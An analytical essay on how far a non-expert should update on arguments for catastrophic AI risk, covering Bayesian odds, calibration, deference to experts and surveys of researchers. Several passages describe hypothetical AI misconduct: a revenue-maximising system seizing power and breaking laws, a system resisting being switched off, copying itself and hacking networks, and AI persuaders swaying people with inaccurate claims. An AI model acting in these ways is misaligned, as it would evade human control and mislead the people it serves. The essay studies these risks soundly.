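# Should a Layperson Update Strongly on AI Risk Arguments? Testimony, Calibration and the Security Mindset

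## What does it mean to update on an argument about AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control over the future, or harm on a similar scale. The debate about it began among a small number of researchers and has since reached the public through podcasts, newspapers and popular books. Most of that audience are laypeople, who lack the technical training to check claims about how engineers build and train AI systems. The experts who have that training disagree with one another, so a layperson has to decide how far to change their mind based on claims they cannot verify.

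One prominent statement of the alarmed view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Collier observes in *More Was Possible* that they wrote it for people who have not followed the specialists' debates. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, is one such reader. He writes an environmental blog and had spent the year reading both hopeful and gloomy accounts of AI. He had not planned to read this book, whose title struck him as hyperbolic.

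Suppose a schoolteacher in a similar position finishes the book. She followed the reasoning and found no flaw in it, but she has no way to tell whether, for instance, training an AI system toward one goal tends to leave it with a different one. How much should the book change her mind?

A layperson's own values will not help her much in judging these arguments. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the danger overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers permanent control of superintelligent AI impossible, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state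 of the technology. They disagree about questions such as how fast AI capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. For 76% of the 1,943 conclusions in the interviews, the supporting argument had at least one unstated premise, so a listener who finds an argument convincing may have accepted a premise that nobody stated. The guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, and the language models had to infer the missing premises, though two human coders checked the output for thirty speakers.

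### The argument in four premises

The book's case closely resembles an argument that AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, files under the name "competent non-aligned agents". Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, give it in four lines, which come to this:

1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
2. People will not work out how to give these systems goals that are compatible with human welfare.
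3. The systems will be highly capable, because developers will build or select them to be, and so they will gain the power to achieve their goals.
4. AI systems will therefore determine the future, and will steer it in ways that conflict with long-run human welfare.

Grace and Young word the last line as a conclusion. It contains a claim of its own, though, which is why it deserves separate scrutiny: that a lead in competence eventually beats every other advantage, including the wealth and the institutions that humans already hold. In a longer version, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, Grace and her co-authors admit that they do not know why this would be the case. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.)

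The second premise is about alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. The longer version gives an example of how even a deliberately chosen goal could go wrong. An advanced system whose only objective is to increase a company's revenue might serve the company very well for a time, then accumulate resources and power without regard for ethics, obeying laws only while breaking them would reduce revenue. The longer version adds that there is no known procedure for giving a powerful system a specific goal. Some researchers think that judging claims of success at alignment takes a security mindset, the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail and which assumptions its safety depends on.

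Much of the dispute is about what "goal" means in the first premise. People usually expect goal-directed AI because systems that carry out long tasks by themselves are worth money. Grace replies, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, that "goal-directedness" is vague, and that the kind economic pressure favours may not be the kind the argument requires. The longer version gives the example of a horse, which is weakly goal-directed and plausibly worth much more to its owner than a horse that zealously optimised for one outcome. If AI companies can sell systems that are weakly goal-directed in this way, the first premise is true, but in a sense that doesn't support the fourth. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds the same gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which assumes with little argument that no near-term route leads to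 superintelligent AI without long-term goals.

This counterargument doesn't remove the danger, because somebody might build the zealous kind anyway. But it makes the first premise less certain, which matters because the argument needs all four premises to hold. AI Impacts call the argument "suggestive but not watertight" and say that whether it succeeds is a question of quantity. A person who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four about a 24% chance. Someone who gives each premise 40% should give all four less than 3%. Both people might describe every premise as plausible. Neither figure is a probability of catastrophe, because the longer version of the argument assumes that humanity will develop superhuman AI and take no special precautions, and because AI could also cause catastrophic harm in other ways.

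### Credences and odds

A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0 to 100%. To update is to change a credence in response to evidence, and a strong update is a large change. The size of the change should depend on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Bayes' rule, the theorem that ties these together, is easiest to use with odds. Odds set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false, so a credence of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The rule is then a single multiplication:

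new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) explains updating with a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, so a patient who tests positive has a 3 in 7 chance, about 43%, of being sick. If the test were positive equally often in both groups, the ratio would be 1, and evidence with a ratio of 1 should leave the odds unchanged (University of Dundee, *5.6 Updating odds*).

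Before the schoolteacher opened the book, her credence in an AI catastrophe (her prior) was 1%. Suppose a case as convincing as the one she read is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Her odds then rise from 1:99 to 5:99, which is a probability of 5/104, or about 4.8%. The factor of five is only illustrative, and whether a popular book could justify it is a separate, harder question.

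By most standards this is a strong update, since reading one book raised her credence almost fivefold. Yet she still gives the catastrophe less than a 5% chance, and her new figure falls near the top of the range of 0.4% to 5% that Grace and Young give for the median views of several expert groups. So a person can think that laypeople should update strongly on the arguments and still think the catastrophe is improbable. The final credence depends heavily on the starting one. The same ratio of 5 would take someone from 10% to 36%, and someone else from 50% to 83%. To get from 1% to even odds, the teacher would need a ratio of 99, which is a lot to ask of any argument she cannot check.

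Odds also help when people react to the book by checking its authors' record, as many do. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a person can be overconfident, and a serial prophet of doom, and still be right. That seems correct. By the odds rule, if someone gives warnings whether or not there is danger, the likelihood ratio of his next warning is close to 1, so the listener should stay near her prior. His false alarms give her no reason to go below it.

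### How probable, how sure, and what to do

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) have judged different things. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls the book's central thesis unproven because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 60% could both accept that verdict. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replies to a blogger who had faulted Yudkowsky and Soares for overconfidence. It says they are arguing that everyone would die, not that one should be more than 90% sure of it. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* does not accept the book's thesis and says the book omits crucial counterarguments, but would happily recommend it to a lay audience.

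Much of this is easier to follow if we separate how likely the catastrophe is, how confident a person is in that estimate, and what actions the estimate justifies.

Being sure of a credence is different from having a high one. Two people might both put the risk at 5%. One has looked at the problem in several ways and keeps getting about 5%. The other is evenly split between a view of AI development on which the risk is 10% and one on which it is close to zero. They would accept the same bet today, but one good piece of evidence could move the second person to 10% or almost zero, while it would hardly move the first. The teacher, who took most of her premises from a book, is probably more like the second person.

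In most fields, forecasters can earn trust in their numbers by being well calibrated, which means that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in twenty of the events they call 5% likely should happen. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can earn trust this way when forecasting an AI catastrophe. There is no set of similar past events to count, and no physical model like the ones astronomers use to estimate the risk from asteroids. Even a long record of forecasts on other questions would be little evidence that someone's forecasts of an AI catastrophe are accurate.

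They support this last point with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows and states the true probability of every event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. For a 95% chance that the first forecaster scores higher, they would both need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, a standard way of marking predictions against outcomes, and on the order of a trillion under the Brier score, another such method. So a person could overstate rare dangers ten-thousandfold and keep an excellent record. This is a serious objection to presenting 1% as though it were a measurement, but it doesn't justify choosing one in a million instead, because the person who prefers that figure has no record of forecasting such catastrophes either.

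What a person should do depends on both their credence and what is at stake. *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) gives the textbook example of a doctor who forms a belief about a patient's illness and then prescribes whatever has the best expected result, given that belief and the doctor's attitude to risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, applies a similar calculation to a whole society, with an imaginary planner who weighs faster economic growth from AI against a chance of extinction. Two planners who agree on that chance could still choose opposite policies, because a planner who is strongly averse to risk will accept almost no chance of extinction, while one who is only weakly averse will accept a much larger chance for the sake of growth.

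Philosophers who dismiss AI risk often leave it unclear which kind of disagreement they have in mind, according to Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*. Do they think that the risk is negligible, or that one should ignore it even though it is not? He sets out a deliberately minimal argument to force the choice. Humanity will develop superintelligent AI sooner or later, and reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance that this happens within five years. Nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it. Credible near-term risks of that size deserve urgent investigation and precaution, and so this one does. (His 1% is for the arrival of the technology; the chance of catastrophe would be lower.)

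The replies he received divide along the line he drew. One reader disagreed about probability, putting the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million. Another thought 1% was too high for the arrival of superintelligence, but said his main objection didn't depend on that figure. He argued that companies, universities and governments already give AI risk plenty of attention, and that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that does not exist. He could share Chappell's credence and still put his money elsewhere.

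Some people object that a tiny probability should not drive action, however large the stakes. This worry is called Pascal's mugging, a term Yudkowsky coined. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) describes it as a problem in which many hypotheses with minuscule probabilities and enormous stakes threaten rational decision-making. If we multiply probability by stakes, a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>40</sup> lives is worth as much as saving 10<sup>20</sup> lives for certain, but hardly anyone thinks they should treat the two alike. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* argues that people routinely insure and guard against risks of one in a million, and that risks at least that probable should not raise the worry. The teacher's 4.8% is tens of thousands of times higher than one in a million.

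Her 4.8% may still be the wrong number to look at, because a decision depends on the probability that the action changes the outcome. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should keep your wallet because the chance that the stranger can fix the toss is tiny. Thornley thinks that an individual's chance of helping to avert an AI catastrophe is high enough to escape this objection, but the teacher would have to argue for that separately, since her 4.8% doesn't establish it.

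Narayanan and Kapoor have a different objection, that the numbers are arbitrary. They write that if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, nobody would act on it without seeing the evidence. They think a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they doubt that a guess can justify, say, restrictions on the open release of AI models. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, whose author works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that stated probabilities at least let others keep track of who predicts AI progress well. That is true of progress over the next few years, but it does not address the difficulty with rare catastrophes.

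The complaint applies most strongly to costly, coercive measures that only make sense if the risk is above a particular figure. Narayanan and Kapoor aim it at public policy, and accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. The complaint applies less to cheap precautions. If a modest amount of safety research would be worth funding whether the risk is 0.5% or 20%, the people deciding on it do not need to know which guess is better.

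## How much is a convincing argument worth to someone who cannot check it?

The likelihood ratio of 5 that took the teacher from 1% to 4.8% is probably too high for someone who cannot check the technical parts of the case, since bad arguments can also convince people. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory of the ancient world, and found it so obviously correct that he could hardly bring himself to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously correct that he felt stupid for having believed Velikovsky. The replies to the rebuttals had the same effect, and this continued for several more rounds.

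Reading other cranks changed Alexander's mind. Each had seemingly overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. At least some of the arguments that had convinced him were therefore wrong, and he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years learning enough to judge for himself, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology. If someone now brings him a good argument that mainstream historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but still won't change his mind.

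Alexander calls this habit epistemic learned helplessness, and thinks it follows from Bayes' rule. If false arguments convince him just as often as true ones, his being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1. That seems right, but a ratio of 1 means that someone who started at 5% should stay at 5%. It doesn't justify refusing to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the argument is correct, as he says he would. He uses the policy mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, but thinks most people should use it almost everywhere, because politicians and con men could otherwise talk them into anything.

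### A simple model

Most people can probably spot some bad arguments even in a field they don't know. Suppose a layperson would be convinced by 90% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones. Her likelihood ratio is then 90/60, or 1.5. If she starts with a 5% credence that an argument is sound, finding it convincing should move her odds from 1:19 to 1.5:19, a credence of about 7%. A trained reader might also be convinced by 90% of sound arguments but by only 10% of unsound ones. He may feel no more convinced than she does, but his likelihood ratio is 9, so his credence should rise from 5% to about 32%.

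For the teacher, who began at 1%, a ratio of 1.5 gives a new credence of about 1.5%. The factor of five would be justified only if unsound arguments convinced her just 18% of the time. She would learn more from an argument that failed to convince her. She is unconvinced by 10% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones, a ratio of one quarter, which would lower a 5% credence to 1.3%.

The model overstates how much she learns from being convinced, because it assumes that the danger is real exactly when the argument for it is sound. People also make bad arguments for true claims. If the danger is real but only half of the arguments for it are sound, those arguments will convince her 75% of the time, and the ratio drops to 1.25.

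Books on AI risk borrow one another's premises, and a reader who missed an error in the first book will probably miss it in the tenth. Multiplying the books' ratios together would be correct only if they were independent tests. With ten books at a ratio of 1.5 each, doing so would raise her odds by a factor of about 58 and take her from 5% to 75%.

In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes to a similar view without the arithmetic. He is very pessimistic himself, yet he tends to think that a non-expert who finishes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about as pessimistic as its authors "is making an error". Their pessimism, he explains, comes from years of looking hard for solutions and not finding any, while the book is a short introduction for the general public. No single book on a wild and controversial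 topic should leave its reader extremely confident. Going from 1% to 90% would take a likelihood ratio of 891. Harms adds that this is a problem with the reader's evidence and does not count against the idea. He agrees with the book and works with its authors, so he has no obvious motive for telling readers to believe it less.

### What persuasion experiments have found

The 90% and 60% above are only illustrative. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* comes closest to measuring them, in an informal poll of about 570 Americans. Each person gave a probability that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one argument, and gave the probability again. The initial probabilities had an average of 24% and a median of 11%. In the main round of 500 people, the arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points. 20%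 of people raised their probability, 15% lowered it and the rest kept it the same. In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their probability as raised it.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, claiming only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Respondents found it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their probabilities. If people find irrelevant arguments as compelling as relevant ones, their ratio may be close to 1. However, AI Impacts call the poll small and scrappy, and the answers were noisy. For example, one person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their probability from 26% to zero.

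A live event moved newcomers more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a talk that Soares gave at Harvard, followed by a conversation in which Kestin put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the mean probability given to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Their estimates rose by 12 points on average, and their confidence grew more than that of people who knew the subject better. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

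Confidence and probability rose together, which Kestin and Soares take as evidence that people were really updating their beliefs. But we would expect the same pattern if a good speaker had won the newcomers over regardless of the argument's merits. No comparison group heard a weaker case or the opposite one, so the survey data can't show which explanation is right. The audience had also chosen to attend, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. Still, newcomers had the most to learn, so some of their larger shift may have been justified.

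*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) examined whether listeners can tell true claims from false ones, though on British policy questions, not AI risk. The preprint comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and first appeared in June 2026. AI systems and human persuaders held text conversations with paid volunteers, who rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, even though the debaters included four world champions and had chosen the topics and prepared in advance.

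The advantage seems to have come from the quantity of information. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated as accurate ones with persuasion and with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

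These are correlations, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not assign true and false claims at random. A policy position also isn't true or false in the way a forecast is. Still, the correlations suggest that feeling you have learned a lot from a book full of unfamiliar facts, or from a chatbot's comments on it, is weak evidence that what you learned is true. The effect also faded among people who answered again five to ten months later, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI systems and from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4 for the human persuaders.

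### The cost of not listening

A person who ignores every persuasive warning will ignore the correct ones too, and if everyone did this, no argument about a new danger could move the public until the damage was visible. Alexander partly accepts this. He thinks people without his habit are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can discover that something that seems basic and unquestionable is wrong. A person's prior also depends on the company they keep. Alexander notes that in some circles, "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird.

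A law student who commented on the essay gives American eugenics as a case in which the establishment was wrong. Nearly everyone involved in its legal history had convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation, and only one justice dissented when the Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*. A layperson would have gone wrong by believing the experts and done well by refusing to listen to clever arguments. Alexander recommends both habits, but they can give opposite answers.

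Believing the experts is known in the literature as epistemic modesty. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, defends a strong version, in which a person's credence should follow the balance of opinion among people at least as well placed to judge, and their own conviction should count for no more than that of one equal. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges, have the same information and have heard each other's reasons. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, having no reason to favour either. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% as well, because each is as likely as the other to be missing something. When one person knows far more than the other, splitting the difference makes no sense, because the less informed opinion gives no reason to adjust the better informed one.

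Yudkowsky takes the other side in *Inadequate Equilibria*. According to a reader's comment on *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, a later part of the book, the thesis is that society sometimes fails to adopt good ideas even when they are easy to find. People should therefore ask case by case whether the experts are likely to have missed something, because general rules about how far to trust experts do more harm than good. Yudkowsky also objects that modesty makes people ignore relevant information about themselves, such as having studied how people misjudge probabilities and practised correcting for it. And he asks why a modest atheist does not defer to the majority of humanity, who believe in God. If she may make an exception there, she is already using her own judgement about when to defer.

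Lewis answers this last point by discounting some opinions. He puts the probability that God exists at about 10%, because most believers did not reach their belief independently and better-informed people tend to be atheists. But choosing such discounts takes judgement, and he concedes that in hard cases the procedure starts to look like the first-hand reasoning it should replace. He also admits that modesty gives him a reason to doubt his own view, since few philosophers who study disagreement accept one as strong.

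Yudkowsky allows people to disagree with experts only if they have some reason to expect the experts to go wrong and themselves to do better. Lewis asks would-be dissenters, "How are you better?", and the teacher has no answer when the question is whether training gives an AI system the goals its developers wanted. She may suspect that people at AI companies play down the danger because their salaries depend on it. That wouldn't give her their knowledge, and she could raise a similar suspicion about people whose careers depend on the danger being real. Lewis also warns against treating a point as decisive when the experts already know it and still disagree. Readers make this mistake if they think that "just switch it off" refutes the whole worry, or that Yudkowsky and Soares prove their case by comparing AI training with human evolution.

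But modesty doesn't justify ignoring the warning. Lewis's rule of thumb is to have little confidence in any answer when experts disagree, including the answer that there is nothing to worry about. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%. If the teacher adopted that figure (leaving aside whether these are the right experts), she would go from 1% to 5%, while updating on her own reaction to the book, at a ratio of 1.5, would take her only to 1.5%.

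The objection that deference protects false consensus is harder to answer. A comment on the forum version of *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes a simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another. Each announces a weighted average of their own observation and the crowd's average so far, and the more they defer to the crowd, the more slowly its average approaches the true weight. If everyone after the first person gives the crowd 90% of the weight, the first person's observation still makes up about two-thirds of the average after a hundred guesses, compared with 1% if nobody deferred.

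Lewis suggests that people keep two credences, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that also takes other people's views into account. They should usually announce the first and act on the second. This would fix the cow problem, as long as people make clear which credence they are giving. It also lets experts pursue an unpopular idea that they think is probably wrong. The teacher loses little by deferring on the technical questions, since her own reading of that evidence would add almost nothing to the average.

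### Who can check which premises

Lewis also suggests a compromise that suits her better, which is to work out for herself how the considerations fit together and defer to others on how much weight each deserves. To do this with the argument for AI risk, she needs to know which steps she can assess herself.

| Kind of step | Example | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, so it has a reason to resist being switched off | Anyone willing to go slowly |
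| Technical claims about training | Training a system toward one goal tends to leave it with a different one | Researchers who train and examine such systems |
| Commercial and political incentives | Rival companies will not hold back together | Economists, historians, people with experience of business or politics and, in part, any attentive reader |
| Reported events | No leading AI lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023 | Anyone who can compare reports |

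Most premises of the argument mix these kinds. The first, that people will build goal-directed systems, is partly about what sells and partly about what "goal" means. The second, that they will not solve alignment, is mostly technical. One counterargument Grace and Young list is that it is unclear whether AI systems would tend to have bad goals. The third combines a forecast about capabilities with a claim about what developers will select for. No profession can check the last step, from superior competence to control of the future, because nobody has seen a contest between humans and more competent AI systems.

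Knowing how to train AI models gives a researcher no special insight into what companies will do under competitive pressure, and a teacher who follows business news may judge that about as well. She can also find out whether a reported event took place, but what the event implies about future AI systems is often a technical question.

Her ratio improves if she checks the steps she can. Suppose half of all unsound arguments fail at a step she can check, and she catches 90% of those. The other half fail on a technical claim and still convince her 60% of the time. Unsound arguments then convince her 35% of the time overall, so her ratio rises from 1.5 to about 2.6, and a 5% credence rises to about 12%. But if nine in ten unsound arguments fail on a technical claim, the same checking raises it only to about 8%.

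### Testing sceptical arguments by logic

Sceptical arguments need the same treatment. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, took three that appear often in the popular media and rewrote each as numbered premises and a conclusion. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has a side in this debate.)

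According to the Distraction Argument, talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today because it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and draws companies and politicians toward the future. A layperson can see without technical knowledge that this conclusion is not about how likely a catastrophe is, since talk of a danger could be distracting even if the danger were real. She can also notice that the argument seems to treat attention as a fixed quantity, so that more for one problem means less for another. Swoboda and colleagues make this second point and also cite facts she could look up. The release of ChatGPT explains the rise in investment better than talk of extinction does, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though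 they allow that some distraction may occur.

The objection to the Argument from Human Frailty relies more on logic. The argument's first premise is that AI threatens humanity's existence only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, ignorance and malice. The conclusion is that, since there are good reasons to work on these failings anyway, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over. But people may have to study the takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

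The first premise is false if "human frailty" excludes cases where several research groups, working separately, each behave sensibly but together produce something dangerous. If the term includes those cases, it also covers every harm from any technology, and the premise is true but uninformative. Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing ordinary human failings would reduce many serious risks from AI, but they find no convincing support for the further claim that takeover scenarios deserve few extra resources.

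A lay reader might well come up with the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument herself. Before a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy and let it access weapons of mass destruction. They could stop at any of these points, or switch it off. Steven Pinker's short version is that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. The argument's weak point is that its premises establish only that people could intervene, and an opportunity to intervene prevents nothing unless people recognise it and act on it.

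Swoboda and colleagues expect little from the checkpoints that come after superintelligence, because such a system could make money on financial markets, hack into military networks and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to shut it down. They find the earlier decision whether to build it a more promising checkpoint, but they doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system in time or agree to hold back, and they point to the labs' refusal to do what the 2023 letter asked. That one refusal is only modest evidence of what companies would do if the signs of danger were clearer. They conclude that the argument faces serious obstacles.

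Their reply relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, which they take to include planning and persuasion. A system that fits this definition would unsurprisingly get past human controls. But the definition doesn't show that anyone will build such a system, or that it would get so far ahead before people noticed. Refuting three arguments for playing down the risk also doesn't show that the risk is large.

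Whether developers could recognise a dangerous system before they finish building it depends on technical facts, such as how far they can trust the tools researchers use to look inside AI models. These tools sometimes produce plausible but misleading explanations. A layperson can work out that the argument depends on this question, but she has to take someone else's word for the answer.

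## Which experts on AI risk should a layperson trust?

Taking someone else's word is often rational. The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that if I have good reason to think that you have good reason to believe something, then I have good reason to believe it too, even if I have never seen your evidence and could not follow it. His most persuasive example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone or vouched for every part of it. If trusting other people never gave anyone good reason to believe something, even these physicists would lack good reason to believe their own result.

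So the teacher is not irrational to rely on researchers for the claim that training tends to leave an AI system with the wrong goal. Philosophers disagree about what she should do with her own opinion once she has heard theirs. Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), holds that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons, because a person who is less likely to be right than the authority makes herself less reliable whenever she lets her own reasons pull her away from the authority's answer. Jennifer Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers and add their word to the evidence we already have. She worries that if an authority such as a cult leader says something monstrous, a follower whose own reasons no longer count has no way to notice that he is wrong.

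On technical questions, the two views lead to nearly the same beliefs. Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions about AI training correctly 90% of the time, and the teacher, guessing independently, 60% of the time. On Zagzebski's view, she should be 90% sure of whatever the expert says. On Lackey's view, she should be about 93% sure when her own guess agrees with the expert's and about 86% sure when it doesn't, so she believes the expert either way. The dispute matters more for steps she can check herself, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The teacher should keep her own reasons there. Zagzebski could agree, since she grants authority only where deferring works better than judging for oneself.

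On either view, the teacher still needs a way to decide whom to believe when experts contradict each other. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use: how well each expert argues against the other, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

### How well the rivals answer each other

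A novice cannot judge an expert's technical premises, but she may notice that one expert keeps answering objections while the other changes the subject. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first expert knows more. The evidence is weak, because a quick and confident reply may only show that the speaker has practised debating.

Public debates about AI are particularly poor for this purpose because they last an hour or two and reward fluency. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, arranged a much longer exchange in 2023, which Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The exchange brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Over eight weeks, the two groups read each other's best material, argued, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

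The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The best short-term question Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether evaluators would judge an AI system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown before 2030. Learning the answer would have closed only about 5% of the gap on average. The researchers concluded that the disagreement came mostly from different long-term expectations and general outlooks. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and wanted strong evidence for extraordinary claims. The worried group gave more weight to the theoretical argument that humans would struggle to control something more intelligent than themselves.

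The two groups were much closer when asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. The worried group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their dispute about this century is therefore about how soon such outcomes might happen. Twenty-two people are too few to represent either camp, but the exercise is evidence against the assumption, common on both sides, that the other side would change its mind if it heard the arguments properly.

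### What the surveys of researchers found

Goldman's second kind of evidence is agreement among experts, but he warns against simply counting how many agree. If a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, their agreement adds nothing to his word, however many there are. Likewise, agreement among researchers who took their view of AI risk from the same few books is weaker evidence than agreement among researchers who reached it independently.

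The best-known evidence about what AI researchers think comes from a survey that AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. It published the newest round in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

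The central question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. For the 2023 round of 2,778 researchers, Kestin and Soares report a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on the same question.

Researchers seem to have become more worried over the year, but by less than the doubling of the medians suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. The mean rose by just two points. Grace and her co-authors reported that in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the newer round, 51% did so across three versions of the question, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

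People who repeat these figures often leave out that the question also covers a permanent loss of control that leaves everyone alive. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the median view as a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". Headlines about the 2023 round made the same mistake. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes them as variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. In the *FAQ* on its methods, AI Impacts admits that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents put on literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low.

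### Who answered, and what they were answering

About nine in ten of the invited researchers did not reply. If their opinions differ from those of the researchers who did, the results will be skewed, a problem known as non-response bias. The views of a self-selected group can differ widely from those of the wider population. When Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before Soares's talk at Harvard, the median answer was about ten times the researchers' median in 2023, though the groups also differed in other ways.

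If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely as everyone else to reply to the AI Impacts survey, the 51% of respondents who did so would correspond to about 34% of those invited. That bias would be substantial, but it would still leave thousands of published AI researchers who think the chance of something like extinction is at least one in ten.

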